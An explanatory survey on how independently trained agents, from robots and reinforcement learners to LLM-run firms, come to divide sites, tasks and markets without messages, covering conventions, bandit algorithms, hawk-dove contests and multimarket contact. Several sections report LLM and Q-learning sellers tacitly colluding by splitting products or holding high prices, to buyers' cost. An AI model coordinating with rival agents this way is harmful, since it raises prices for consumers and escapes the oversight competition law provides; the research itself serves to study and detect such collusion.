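# Spontaneous division of territory and labor among independently trained agents

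## What it means to divide territory or work without agreeing to

In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) simulated markets in which two firms could each make the same two products. Each firm had a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that decided every round how much of each product to make. The models could not send each other messages, and nobody had told them to split the market, but in many of these markets one firm came to supply one product and its rival the other. Either firm could have earned more for a round by making its rival's product again, but in the clearest runs neither did. How did the firms arrive at this split, and why did it last?

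A partition is a lasting pattern in which each agent (a person, a robot, a firm, a program) keeps to its own part of something they could all use. Agents may divide a space, as when two robots each have their own charging bay. They may divide tasks, as when one cook chops and the other watches the stove. Or they may divide customers, products or sales areas, which economists call market division. In practice these overlap. Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone (2021), in *Self-organized division of cognitive labor*, had pairs of people search a grid of 64 tiles and treated every tile as a small task, so dividing the map also divided the work. Two robots that happen to pick different bays once have avoided a collision, but they have a partition only if each keeps returning to its own bay.

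Agents acting "without communicating" send each other no messages, but they can still observe a good deal. In the grid search, the two people sat at isolated computers and did not know who their partner was, but a tile changed color when both had opened it, and each could see the other's guess about what the grid was hiding. Sellers can often work out what a rival is doing from market prices and their own sales. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) describes trading agents deliberately designed without messages, since each agent would have had to learn both what to send and how to read what it received. Each agent instead observes the effects of its partner's actions, so the environment becomes an "implicit communication channel".

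The line between coordinating with and without messages is not perfectly sharp. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), a simulated kitchen, agents that had trained together began placing an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal, which was effectively a message. The workable test is whether the agents have a channel built for messages, not whether any information passes between them.

### Games, conventions and learning

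The charging-bay example comes from *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026). Two robots start midway between two bays, each with room for one robot, and must choose a bay at the same moment. If each robot gets a point when they choose differently and nothing when they collide, this is an anti-coordination game, in which each player does better by choosing something different from the other.

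A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. When the two robots choose between the bays, there are two obvious equilibria. The first robot takes the left bay and the second takes the right, or the reverse. In a third equilibrium, each robot tosses a fair coin to choose, and they end up in different bays half the time.

Dividing the bays is difficult because the payoffs don't favor either of the two equilibria in which the robots take different bays. If the robots are identical and follow the same fixed rule, they drive to the same bay every time. They can separate if they choose at random, so the charging-bay paper overstates the problem when it says that identical robots can never separate, whatever strategy they adopt. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows that with *n* options, a player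 that picks evenly at random will differ from its partner with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, whatever the partner does. That is one half for two bays and nine tenths for ten. Symmetry breaking is any process by which agents that start alike come to behave differently, whether by chance or deliberately.

Jobs with more tasks have more equilibria. Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone give an example with three tasks, *x*, *y* and *z*, in which two players score if they cover all three between them. One can do *x* and *y* while the other does *z*, or one can do only *x* while the other does *y* and *z*. Payoffs cannot explain why a pair ends up with one division when several have the same payoff.

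Philosophers call a pattern of behavior a convention when it is one of several that would work equally well and people keep to it because others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the examples of driving on the right and David Hume's two men in a rowing boat, who fall into a common stroke without promising each other anything. *Convention for One Thought* (2026), which follows the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account, uses the example of greetings. Some groups bow and some shake hands, and either works as long as the group settles on one. A partition is slightly different because the parties have to do different things. If two agents divide a pair of bays, there must be some difference between them that determines who takes which, and one of them can end up with the better bay.

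Many of the agents in this field reach their conventions by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. The simplest version is Q-learning, which Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, use for simulated sellers. The program keeps a table with one number for each combination of a situation (the prices both firms charged last time) and an action (the price to charge next). After each round it adjusts the number it has just used:

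new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + δ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate and δ the discount factor. If α = 0.15, δ = 0.95, the old value is 10, the reward is 2 and the best next value is 10, then the new value is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (2 + 0.95 × 10), or 10.225. Early on the program tries many prices at random. Later it nearly always picks the price with the highest value. The table has no separate entry for the rival, whose price is just part of the situation.

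LLM agents mostly adapt in another way. The model stays fixed while the market runs, but each round it reads a record of recent rounds and its own notes. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) found that Q-learners, LLMs that only read the record, and LLMs they trained further by reinforcement learning behave quite differently from one another.

In a repeated game, the same players play many times, so what a player does today can change what others do tomorrow. The discount factor, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next period's payoff relative to this one's. At 0.95, a hundred points next round are worth 95 now. Suppose a seller gains 5 points today by trespassing on a rival's product, then loses 1 point in every later round because of the rival's response. Those later losses are worth 19 points today at a discount factor of 0.95, so the seller should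 stay out, but only 1 point at 0.5, so it should trespass.

Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals limit competition for this kind of reason without an agreement. The US Supreme Court, in a 1993 judgment quoted in an OECD paper, described the process as "not in itself unlawful". Competition law targets agreements, as Tran and Yu note, and may not apply to rivals who never made one.

### Three meanings of "independently trained"

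Sometimes the agents learn side by side in one environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, defines independent learning as each agent running an ordinary single-agent method and treating all the others as part of its environment. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) describes the alternative, a centralized learner that learns values for combinations of its members' actions. Independent learners have no shared controller or agreed plan, but they are not statistically independent. Each one's environment contains the others, which are also changing, and what it learns fits the partners it happened to have.

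Sometimes the agents train separately and meet only afterward. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) describe hypothetical robots that swerve to avoid collisions in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Left and right work equally well, so each training run settles on one of them by chance, and robots from different runs crash half the time. Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with such unfamiliar agents at the first meeting. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a version in which the designers may agree on a learning rule beforehand but not on details such as random seeds.

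*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) measured how well independently trained agents play together in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where a perfect score is 25. Agents trained by one standard method averaged 23.97 with their training partner and 2.52 with partners from other runs. Training them on randomly relabeled versions of the game, to keep them from relying on arbitrary labels such as card colors, raised the average with partners from other runs to 15.32.

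Sometimes the agents are copies of one model, as Lin and colleagues' two sellers were, so they are not independent in origin. Whatever inclines one copy toward the left bay inclines the other toward it too, which makes it easier for them to match and harder to differ. Ballestero and colleagues asked people and 16 LLMs to name something, such as a city, and rewarded them either for giving the same answer as a partner or for giving a different one. When rewarded for matching, copies of an LLM matched 72 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people. When rewarded for differing, the copies still gave the same answer 27 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for people.

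Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in single-round games, where there is no history to learn from, in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*. Several open-weight models (models anyone can download) came close to the worst possible outcome in anti-coordination games. Two commercial models did much better, so a capable enough model can sometimes overcome the handicap of sameness.

Results from one of these settings can fail badly in another, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) show most clearly in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers, switched learning off, and measured prices on an index that is 0 at the one-round Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. Sellers averaged 0.669 with the partner they had trained with, but only 0.134 with sellers from other runs. The paper describes the high price as "a convention a pair keeps". Eschenbaum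 and colleagues had found the same collapse earlier, except that sellers that could react only to their own last price learned cruder patterns, which survived a change of partner under some market conditions. Sellers that keep learning after the change can also rebuild high prices, but it takes them a great many rounds.

These experiments are about prices, and a division of territory might carry over to new partners better or worse than pricing behavior does. A split that follows a visible difference, such as a product that one firm makes more cheaply, would probably survive a change of partner more easily than one that arose by chance.

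Evidence from copies needs similar care. Lee (2026) points out in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that most of what researchers know about collusion among pricing algorithms comes from markets where every seller runs the same one. Lee tested various mixtures of four LLMs from four companies in a simulated market and found that mixing did not in itself reduce collusion. Which models were in the mix mattered more. Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of different LLMs agreed less often than pairs of copies, whether or not agreement benefited them. LLMs from different companies fit none of the three settings neatly, since they were trained separately but on much the same text.

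### Who gains, what holds a division in place and what it misses

Two robots that each take a bay are both better off without making anyone else worse off, whereas two sellers that each take a product may both be better off because their customers pay more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats miscoordination, conflict and collusion as separate ways for groups of AI agents to fail, but the same split can fix miscoordination between the sellers and amount to collusion against the buyers. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation among the open problems. It therefore helps to ask who is better off under a given division, and what alternative it is being compared with.

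Market division can be measured with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the firms' squared market shares. Two firms with half the market each have an HHI of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the lowest possible for two firms. An 80–20 split gives 0.68, and one firm with the whole market gives 1. If firms divide a market completely by product, the HHI for each product is 1.

A high HHI shows that the firms have separated, but not whether anyone has been harmed. To measure that, Lin and colleagues use a consumer surplus ratio. Consumer surplus is what buyers were willing to pay minus what they did pay. The ratio divides it by its value in the one-round equilibrium of Cournot competition, a market model in which firms choose quantities and total supply sets the price. A ratio below 1 means buyers are worse off than in that equilibrium.

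A division can last for different reasons. A robot that leaves its own bay for an occupied one hurts itself, so that partition needs no guarding. A seller, however, might profit from trespass if its rival didn't retaliate. It may stay home because it has learned that its rival will retaliate enough to make trespass unprofitable, which is enforcement. Or it may stay home out of habit. Most of the sellers that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained had not found a more profitable plan that was available against their own partner. Prices and market shares look alike in both cases, so Tran and Yu, who count only enforced outcomes as collusion, rely on a forced-deviation test. They copy a running market, make one agent cheat in the copy, and compare how its rival responds. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to undo the division, because outlawing threats would do little if habit sustains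 it.

Finally, a division can leave work undone, because agents that avoid each other may also avoid places where someone is needed. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical LLM cooks all went to the same kitchen station, and none of them prepared the ingredient it required.

Measures of success can hide gaps in coverage. Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone score a pair by counting the tiles that at least one player opened, subtracting those that both opened, and dividing by 64. A pair that opens 48 tiles with no overlap scores 0.75, the same as a pair that opens 56 with an overlap of 8, even though the first pair leaves 16 tiles unsearched and the second leaves 8. A pair scores 0 whether both players search everything or neither searches anything. Gaps are even harder to see in a market, because buyers who give up on a product at the higher price do not appear in any seller's market share.

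## Theory: how separate learners end up in different places

Two agents repeatedly choose between site A and site B, with no messages and no plan. An agent alone at a site earns 1, and two agents at the same site earn 0.4 each. As with the charging bays, the payoffs don't determine which agent should go where. But each agent earns more when the other is at a different site, and that is usually enough to separate them.

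### Two learners and two sites

Suppose the rival picks site A with probability *y*. Going to A earns 0.4 when the rival is there and 1 when it isn't, which averages 1 − 0.6*y*. Going to B earns 0.4 + 0.6*y* on average. Subtracting one from the other gives

advantage of A over B = 0.6(1 − 2*y*)

If the rival goes to site A 60 percent of the time, A is worth 0.12 less than site B. If the rival picks each site half the time, the sites are worth the same, so an agent has no reason to prefer either. When both agents pick this way, they average 0.7 each, although they would get 1 each if they went to different sites.

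Would two learners stay at this even mix? A standard way to find out is the replicator dynamic, a model of learning that comes from evolutionary biology. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) describes each action as a species whose share of the population grows in proportion to its relative fitness. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (2017) recommends the model for analyzing how several agents learn at once. If the first agent picks A with probability *x* and the second with probability *y*, then

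rate of change of *x* = *x*(1 − *x*) × 0.6(1 − 2*y*)

rate of change of *y* = *y*(1 − *y*) × 0.6(1 − 2*x*)

Near the even mix, *x*(1 − *x*) is about 1/4. If *x* = 1/2 + *u* and *y* = 1/2 + *v*, then *u* and *v* are the two agents' leanings toward A. *u* changes at the rate −0.3*v*, and *v* at the rate −0.3*u*. The difference *u* − *v* therefore grows at 0.3 times its size, while the sum *u* + *v* shrinks at the same proportional rate.

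Mathematicians call such a point a saddle, because it is stable in one direction and unstable in another. If both agents lean toward A, A gets crowded and both drift back. If one leans toward A and the other toward B, each gives the other a reason to lean further.

The difference doubles about every 2.3 units of time (the number of rounds in a unit depends on how fast the agents learn). If one agent starts at 51 percent for A and the other at 49 percent, the first takes about 15 units to reach 95 percent. If they start at 50.1 and 49.9 percent, it takes about 23 units. Making the head start ten times smaller therefore increases the time to partition by only about half.

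The same thing happens far from the even mix. The first and second agents' log odds of choosing A are ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) and ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), and the gap between them changes at the rate 1.2(*x* − *y*). The gap therefore keeps growing in favor of the agent that starts out more likely to choose A, and that agent settles on A permanently, unless either agent starts with one of its two choices ruled out.

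This model leaves out forgetting, which can keep the agents from separating. Suppose each agent's leaning also fades at a rate *f*, because old experience counts for less. Near the even mix, the difference now grows at 0.3 − *f*. The agents still separate when *f* is 0.1, though more slowly, but when *f* is 0.4 they never do and keep colliding half the time. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports the same pattern across a wide range of two-player games, with learning settling on a mixture when the payoffs are small and on one of several fixed patterns when the incentive to coordinate is strong. Two agents that lose little from a collision may therefore never divide territory or labor.

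### When identical agents stay identical

If *x* equals *y* exactly, the two stay equal, and under the equations both agents converge to the even mix. Agents that actually randomize will then end up in different places half the time. Deterministic copies can do much worse, and learning may not help them, because each collision adds the same bad result to both records.

Trinh and Combes (2021) observed learners doing this in *A High Performance, Low Complexity Algorithm for Multi-Player Bandits*. In a bandit problem (named after slot machines), a player repeatedly picks one of several "arms" without knowing their average rewards. In the multi-player version, players that pick the same arm in the same round collide and get no reward. The main motivation is radio, where devices that transmit on the same channel at the same time interfere with each other.

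Trinh and Combes tested two players choosing between two arms, which paid off 90 percent and 10 percent of the time. Each player ignored the other, used its own results so far to estimate how good each arm could plausibly be, and picked the arm with the higher estimate. In almost 200 of 500 runs, losses from collisions kept mounting for all 10,000 rounds.

The remedy was to add a small private random number to each figure. The noise shrinks as the game goes on and is typically about 0.01 by round 100. None of the 500 noisy runs got stuck. Trinh and Combes could not prove that the noisy version always works, though they suspect it does.

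*Multi-Player Bandits Revisited* (2017) found that, without noise, these self-interested learners did surprisingly well in most simulations but occasionally had very large losses, for instance with two or three players and three arms. Boursier and Perchet (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits*, add that the proof of unending losses covers only idealized computers with unlimited precision. The evidence for real computers comes from simulations.

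Noise is one way to break the symmetry, and history is another. If each agent's payoffs vary independently by luck, two copies soon have different records, and the difference grows as they move away from the saddle. Labels can also break the symmetry. Boursier and Perchet describe early algorithms that ranked the players in advance, so that player 1 took the best arm, player 2 the second best, and so on. In a fairer variant, the players rotate through the good arms, each one step behind another. Ranks prevent collisions, but somebody has to assign them beforehand, which is close to an agreement. People can sometimes use a visible feature of the situation instead, but this is harder for copies of one AI model.

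### From two sites to many

With *n* agents and *n* sites there are *n*ⁿ ways to choose, and *n*! of them put one agent at each site. If all the agents pick at random simultaneously, the chance that they all choose different sites is *n*!/*n*ⁿ. That is 50 percent for two agents, 22 percent for three, 9.4 percent for four and 0.04 percent for ten. If the whole group redrew after every failure, four agents would need 10.7 draws on average and ten would need about 2,756.

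Agents separate much faster if each one stays when it is alone and redraws only after a collision. Boursier and Perchet compare two versions of this rule. Under Rand Orthogonalisation, an agent redraws after any collision, so an agent that is still searching can dislodge one that already had a site to itself. Under Musical Chairs, an agent stays for good at the first site where it is alone, even if others collide with it later. For four agents and four sites, averaging over all possible draws gives 8.9 rounds for Rand Orthogonalisation and 5.5 for Musical Chairs.

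Musical Chairs comes from Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak (2015), in *Multi-Player Bandits*. Their full algorithm also has to find out which arms are worth having and how many players there are. Each player does the following:

1. For a fixed number of rounds, pick any of the *K* arms at random. Count the collisions, and keep an average payout for each arm from the rounds without one.
2. Rank the arms, and use the collision count to estimate the number of players, *N*.
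3. Pick one of the best *N* arms at random. After a collision, pick again.
4. After the first round without a collision, stay on that arm for the rest of the game.

The estimate in step 2 works because a player avoids a collision only if none of the other *N* − 1 players chooses the same arm, which has probability (1 − 1/*K*)ᴺ⁻¹. With ten arms, a player that avoids collisions in 73 percent of its rounds estimates that there are four players, since 0.9³ is 0.729.

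In step 3 an unsettled player always has a free arm available, because there are as many arms as players. The player picks a given free arm with probability 1/*N*, and the chance that nobody else picks the same one is at least 1/*e*, or about 37 percent. Rosenski and colleagues use a more cautious figure that allows for latecomers. They prove that a player settles within *e*²*N* rounds on average, which is about 30 rounds for four players.

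Their main guarantee bounds the total loss compared with a perfect division from the first round. With high probability, the players estimate everything correctly in step 1. If they do, the expected loss is at most *T*₀*N* + 2*e*²*N*², where *T*₀ is the number of exploring rounds. The total length of the game does not appear in the bound because there are no more collisions once everyone has settled.

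Nearly all of that loss comes from exploring, because finding out which sites are good takes far longer than dividing them up. Their formula requires about 144,000 rounds to tell apart, with 95 percent confidence, ten arms whose payouts differ by 0.1. That figure is very conservative, and 3,000 rounds were enough in their simulation with six players and ten arms.

The guarantee holds only if every player runs the algorithm, there are fewer players than arms, and nobody joins or leaves. For changing groups, Rosenski and colleagues have all the players restart the algorithm at regular intervals, timed by a shared clock.

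They show why some kind of restart is needed by analyzing an earlier method without one. One player settles on the better of two arms. A second player arrives late and collides whenever it tries that arm, so it never learns what the arm is worth. When the first player leaves, the newcomer may keep to the worse arm almost indefinitely, because it has no experience showing that the better one is now free.

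Another problem arises when agents value the sites differently. Suppose agent 1 gets 0.05 at site A and 1 at site B, while agent 2 gets 0 at A and 0.05 at B. If agent 1 settles at A and agent 2 at B, they earn a total of 0.10. Swapping would raise the total to 1, but agent 2 would lose 0.05, so a rule that allows swaps only by mutual consent leaves them where they are. Boursier and Perchet use a case like this to show that such a division can be arbitrarily bad for the group.

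To find the best assignment, the players have to share what they know about their payoffs, and some algorithms have them do this through collisions. The designer programs the players to read a collision at an appointed time as a 1 and its absence as a 0. Players can then send each other their estimates in binary and, in theory, do about as well as a central controller could.

### More agents than sites

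In *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, Cigler and Faltings (2014) study *N* agents competing for *C* radio channels, where *N* ≥ *C*, so some agents may have to go without. Each agent starts by transmitting on a random channel. If it succeeds, it keeps the channel. If it collides, it goes silent with probability *p* and otherwise tries the same channel again. A silent agent listens to one random channel per round and, if that channel is free, transmits on it in the next round.

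Suppose, for example, that two agents compete for one channel with *p* = 1/2. After a collision, there is a one-half chance that exactly one of them goes silent, leaving the channel to the other. There is a one-quarter chance that both persist and collide again, and a one-quarter chance that both go silent, notice the free channel and return together. On average, they take 2.5 rounds to settle who keeps the channel.

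For the general case Cigler and Faltings prove that the expected number of rounds grows no faster than

*C*/(1 − *p*) × (*C* + (log *N*)/*p*)

Every channel ends up with exactly one user. The time this takes depends on the number of agents only through its logarithm, so having many agents slows the process very little.

The losers, however, stay silent forever. To spread the benefits, Cigler and Faltings let all the agents observe a common signal with *K* possible values and learn a separate division for each value. The signal can be unrelated to radio, such as a clock. An agent that loses when the clock reads 1 may win when it reads 2. They measure fairness with the Jain index, which is 1 when every agent gets the same share and here equals *CK*/(*CK* + *N* − *C*). With two agents and one channel, the index is 0.5 for one signal value and 0.91 for ten.

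All of this assumes that agents back off when the rule requires it. Cigler and Faltings acknowledge that if agents lose nothing by using a channel, a selfish agent could keep transmitting until everyone else was better off giving up, which game theorists call the "bully" strategy.

### Why an intruder gives way

The biologist John Maynard Smith used the hawk-dove game to analyze contests in which two agents want the same site and either could fight for it. A hawk fights for the site, and a dove leaves if the other fights. Suppose the site is worth 2 points and losing a fight subtracts 4. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning, so each averages (2 − 4)/2, or −1. A hawk that meets a dove gets 2, and the dove gets 0. Two doves get 1 each on average.

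If the contestants cannot tell each other apart, at equilibrium each plays hawk half the time. Their average payoff is 0.5 each, because a quarter of their meetings end in a fight.

Now suppose one of them was there first. Maynard Smith's "bourgeois" strategy is to play hawk as the owner and dove as the intruder. If everyone follows it and each agent is the owner half the time, nobody fights and everyone averages 1. An agent that always played hawk would get 2 as the owner but −1 as the intruder, because it would fight every owner, so it would average 0.5. An agent that always played dove would also average 0.5. An agent would do worse by switching to either strategy, so the convention sustains itself.

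Ownership works as a convention because both agents can see which of them is the owner, and only one of them can be. Arriving first does not need to make the owner stronger or the site more valuable to it, and it does neither. By the same reasoning, a convention in which the owner always gives way to the intruder would be just as stable, although the agents would keep changing places.

The bourgeois convention requires a fight to cost more than the site is worth. If the site were worth 6 and the cost were still 4, agents would stop deferring to owners, because an agent that always played hawk would average 3.5 against followers of the convention, who average 3 among themselves.

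Musical Chairs also has a built-in owner-stays rule, but as in the two-site game, trespassers only hurt themselves. In the hawk-dove game, an intruder would benefit from taking the site if the owner gave way, so the convention depends on enforcement.

### When dividing the work pays

Agents can divide a job they would do better to share, or crowd together when dividing the job would be better. The second mistake occurs in the two-site game if site B yields only 0.3 to an agent alone there and A yields the same as before. Two agents at A get 0.4 each, and neither will move to B because it would lose 0.1. B therefore stays empty, although the other agent would gain 0.6 if one moved, raising the pair's total from 0.8 to 1.3.

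Whether a team should divide its work depends partly on how its members' efforts combine. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) consider a team whose members each have one unit of effort to spread over several tasks. One formula turns the efforts on a task into a score for that task, and another turns the task scores into a reward for the team. They measure the gain from specializing as the difference between the best reward the team can get when its members may act differently and the best it can get when they must all spread their effort in the same way.

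In a simple example, two agents share two tasks, and the team's reward is the lower of the two task scores. If only the largest effort on a task counts, as when one searcher is enough to find a lost object, the team scores 0.5 when both agents split their effort evenly and 1 when each takes one task. If the smallest effort counts, as when both agents have to lift something together, splitting evenly still scores 0.5, but specializing scores 0 because each task has an agent missing. If the average effort counts, the team scores 0.5 either way.

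Amir and colleagues prove more generally that if a task's score rises whenever the same total effort is spread less equally among the agents (strict Schur-convexity), and a higher score on any task always raises the team's reward, then specializing helps. The exception is when the best uniform plan is for every agent to put all its effort into one task. If a task's score never rises when effort becomes less equal, specializing doesn't help. The benefit also depends on how the task scores combine into the team's reward. Agents have no reason to spread out if only the team's best task is rewarded, but they must cover every task if the reward depends on the worst one.

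When agents cannot split their effort between tasks, dividing the tasks can help even in the example where the average counts. If each agent must choose one task, two agents that act alike leave the other task undone and score 0, while two that divide the tasks score 0.5. A robot cannot be at two bays at once, so dividing space often helps even where dividing effort would not.

Amir and colleagues tested the theory in a one-step game with four agents and four tasks. They trained teams under all nine combinations of smallest, average and largest, and the learned gains matched the predicted ones exactly. In simulations where agents had to travel to goals, or where two chasers had to catch two runaways, specializing again helped only under the kinds of reward identified by the theory. Results from a football drill, where one player had to score while another blocked an opponent, also matched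 the theory's predictions well.

They also ran the test in reverse, using a program to adjust the reward formulas so that the gain from specializing was as large as possible. The program found the combination the theory predicts, in which unequal effort raises a task's score and neglecting any task lowers the team's score.

Agents that shared a single neural network could still take different roles once they could sense one another, because the same network produces different actions from different inputs.

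A second condition concerns time and space. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, argue that agents should specialize when they would get in each other's way by each doing the whole job. Their formula adapts Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much extra processors can speed up a program. For two agents it is

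speed-up = 1 / (sum over subtasks of *f*/*s*)

*f* is the fraction of the total time that a subtask takes, and *s* is 2 if both agents can do that subtask at the same time and 1 if they can't. If two cooks share one pot, cooking takes 40 percent of the time, and they can do everything else at the same time, the speed-up is 1/(0.4/1 + 0.6/2), or 1.43. With a second pot it is 2, and the cooks may as well make their own soups from start to finish. The lower the speed-up, the stronger the case for one cook to fetch ingredients while the other serves.

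Mieczkowski and colleagues tested this in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen for two agents, using 3,200 combinations of layout, equipment and recipe. They trained five pairs of agents on each combination and analyzed the best pair. They measured specialization by comparing how often each agent performed each kind of action, with scores from 0 (the same mix of actions) to 1 (no overlap).

About 75 percent of the pairs scored at least 0.5. Specialization averaged 0.77 in kitchens with one pot and 0.57 in those with two, and it was higher in kitchens with more bottlenecks. The correlation between predicted speed-up and specialization had the expected sign but was only −0.49, partly because agents in bigger kitchens specialized more regardless of bottlenecks. When Mieczkowski and colleagues used only five-by-five kitchens, the correlation strengthened to −0.67, and the formula classified pairs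 as specialists or generalists with 91 percent accuracy.

The effect of kitchen size suggested that some of the specialization was a mistake, so Mieczkowski and colleagues enlarged a kitchen without changing the best way to cook in it. For three-onion soup, the best strategy was for both agents to do everything. In the smallest version, pairs averaged 0.31 for specialization and earned an average reward of 13.7. In the largest, average specialization rose to 0.75 and the average reward fell by about half, to 6.7. The researchers suggest that a narrow role is easier to learn when there is more to explore.

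They also say that specialization rises when the extra space is closed to the agents, but their figures do not support this. In that condition, rewards for three-onion soup still fell, while specialization had almost no correlation with kitchen size (−0.04). For one-onion soup, reward did not reliably depend on kitchen size. So the experiment shows that learners can settle into a wasteful division of labor, but not that larger worlds always lead to one.

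## Theory: why rival firms may stay out of each other's markets, and who gains

Enforcement keeps a firm out of its rival's market only if the firm would lose more from the resulting competition than it would gain by entering.

### When staying out pays

Suppose two firms can each make two products, A and B. Firm 1 makes A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and firm 2 makes B for 40 and A for 50. If the firms together make *Q* units of a product, each unit sells for 100 − *Q*/2. Lin and colleagues used these figures in their experiment with LLM sellers.

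If each firm makes only the product it can make more cheaply, firm 1 has A to itself. Its most profitable output is 60 units, which sell for 70 each. It earns a profit of 30 on each unit, or 1,800 per round. Firm 2 earns the same from B.

If they compete, both firms make both products. In the one-round Cournot equilibrium, a firm with unit cost *c* whose rival has unit cost *r* makes

2(100 − 2*c* + *r*)/3

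units of a product. That is 46.7 units from the cheaper maker and 26.7 from the other, and the price falls to 63.3. Each firm earns about 1,089 from its own product and 356 from its rival's, which makes 1,444 in all after rounding. Dividing the products is therefore worth about 356 more per round to each firm.

Suppose firm 1 starts making B while firm 2 keeps making its usual 60 units. Firm 1 does best by making 20 units, which lowers the price of B from 70 to 60. Firm 1 then earns a profit of 10 on each unit, or 200 in total, while firm 2's profit falls by 600.

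Whether that 200 is worth having depends on what firm 2 does next. Suppose that after any trespass both firms compete over both products in every later round, a plan that game theorists call a grim trigger. Firm 1 then loses 356 in every round after the first. With a discount factor of δ, those losses are worth 356 × δ/(1 − δ) today, so staying out pays if

200 ≤ 356 × δ/(1 − δ)

which means that δ must be at least 200/(200 + 356), or 0.36. For any division of this kind, the threshold is the one-round gain from entry divided by the sum of that gain and the later loss per round.

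The threat is credible because competing is each firm's best choice once it expects the other to compete.

If the products cost both firms 50, a division is harder to maintain. Each firm earns 1,250 from its own product, against 1,111 under competition, so it loses only 139 per round if the division ends. A firm that enters the other's market no longer has a cost disadvantage, and it gains 312.5. The threshold rises to 312.5/(312.5 + 139), or 0.69.

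Permanent retaliation is a drastic response if firms sometimes enter a rival's market by accident. Byford and Gans (2014), in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*, give the example of an overzealous manager who doesn't know about the arrangement and enters without permission. They show that shorter punishments raise the firms' expected profits but make the division less stable. At costs of 40 and 50, one round of competition is enough to deter entry if δ is at least 200/356, or 0.56. At equal costs, one round is never enough, because even a perfectly patient firm would gain 312.5 from entry and lose only 139 from the punishment. The punishment would have to last at least three rounds.

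Byford and Gans also consider a more selective response, in which only the firm whose market was invaded retaliates, entering a share of the invader's markets in proportion to the invasion. In their model, this proportional response is more profitable and more stable than an all-out fight between the two firms, because a small mistake leads only to a small fight.

Patient firms will not necessarily divide their products. Byford and Gans prove that competing everywhere in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor. Like the two robots choosing between bays, the firms have several possible patterns of behavior, and their patience determines only which ones can last. The calculation also assumes that the firms foresee retaliation, which learning programs may not do.

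### Firms that meet in several markets

The two firms in the example can trade one product for the other only because they meet in both markets, which economists call multimarket contact. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when this contact lets firms limit competition more than they could in each market separately.

A firm that expects retaliation in every market might as well cheat in every market. It therefore compares its total gain from cheating with its total later loss. A market where the firms are more patient than they need to be to resist cheating can make up for one where they aren't patient enough.

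Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, gives a simple example. Two firms sell identical goods in two markets and compete on price. In the first market, they can keep the price high if the discount factor δ, the weight they put on future profits, is at least 0.5. In the second, future profits count for less and the discount factor is δ², so δ must be at least 0.707. If the firms treat the two markets as one, they need only δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ of at least 0.618. When δ is 0.65, therefore, they can keep both prices high only by linking the markets.

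Linking does nothing, however, if the markets and the firms are identical and returns are constant (each extra unit costs the same to make). This is Bernheim and Whinston's irrelevance result. If all costs in the example are 50 and the firms share both products instead of dividing them, each firm makes 25 units of each product, half the monopoly output of 50. A firm that cheats on one product raises its output to 37.5 units and gains 78, then loses 69 in every later round, so the threshold is 78/(78 + 69), or 0.53. If it cheats on both, it gains 156 and then loses 139 per round, so the threshold is still 0.53, as it would be with a hundred such products.

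The second market matters a great deal when the firms have different strengths, because each firm can stay out of one market in return for the other firm staying out of the other. Suppose A were the only product, and it cost firm 1 40 to make and firm 2 50. Firm 2 would earn 356 per round from A under competition and nothing by staying out, so no discount factor would be high enough to keep it out. With a second product, B, firm 2 still gives up 356 by staying out of A, but it gains 711 on B because firm 1 stays out of B.

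Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021), in *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition*, call a related condition "symmetric positioning", where one firm can tolerate a higher price in one market without being tempted to cheat, and its rival can do so in the other. They show that without this condition, linking the markets can do little to raise prices. They estimated the effect for two Israeli firms that lead in both packaged hummus and instant coffee, and found that linking the markets could raise prices only slightly. They suggest this is partly because the more popular brand did not belong to one firm in hummus and to the other in coffee.

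Their estimate concerns what the two firms could sustain if they tried, and firms may not use every opportunity to collude.

Linking markets can also make colluding firms worse off when they cannot see what their rivals are doing. In another of Thomas's examples, each of two markets has a one-in-four chance of a slump, which a firm cannot tell from a rival's secret price cut. If the firms treat the markets separately and end collusion only where a slump occurs, collusion survives in both markets with probability 9/16 and in exactly one with probability 6/16. If a slump in either market ends collusion in both, collusion still survives in both with probability 9/16, but it never survives in just one. In Thomas's full model, where the firms choose their responses more carefully, linking two markets still doesn't raise profits if both have too little uncertainty.

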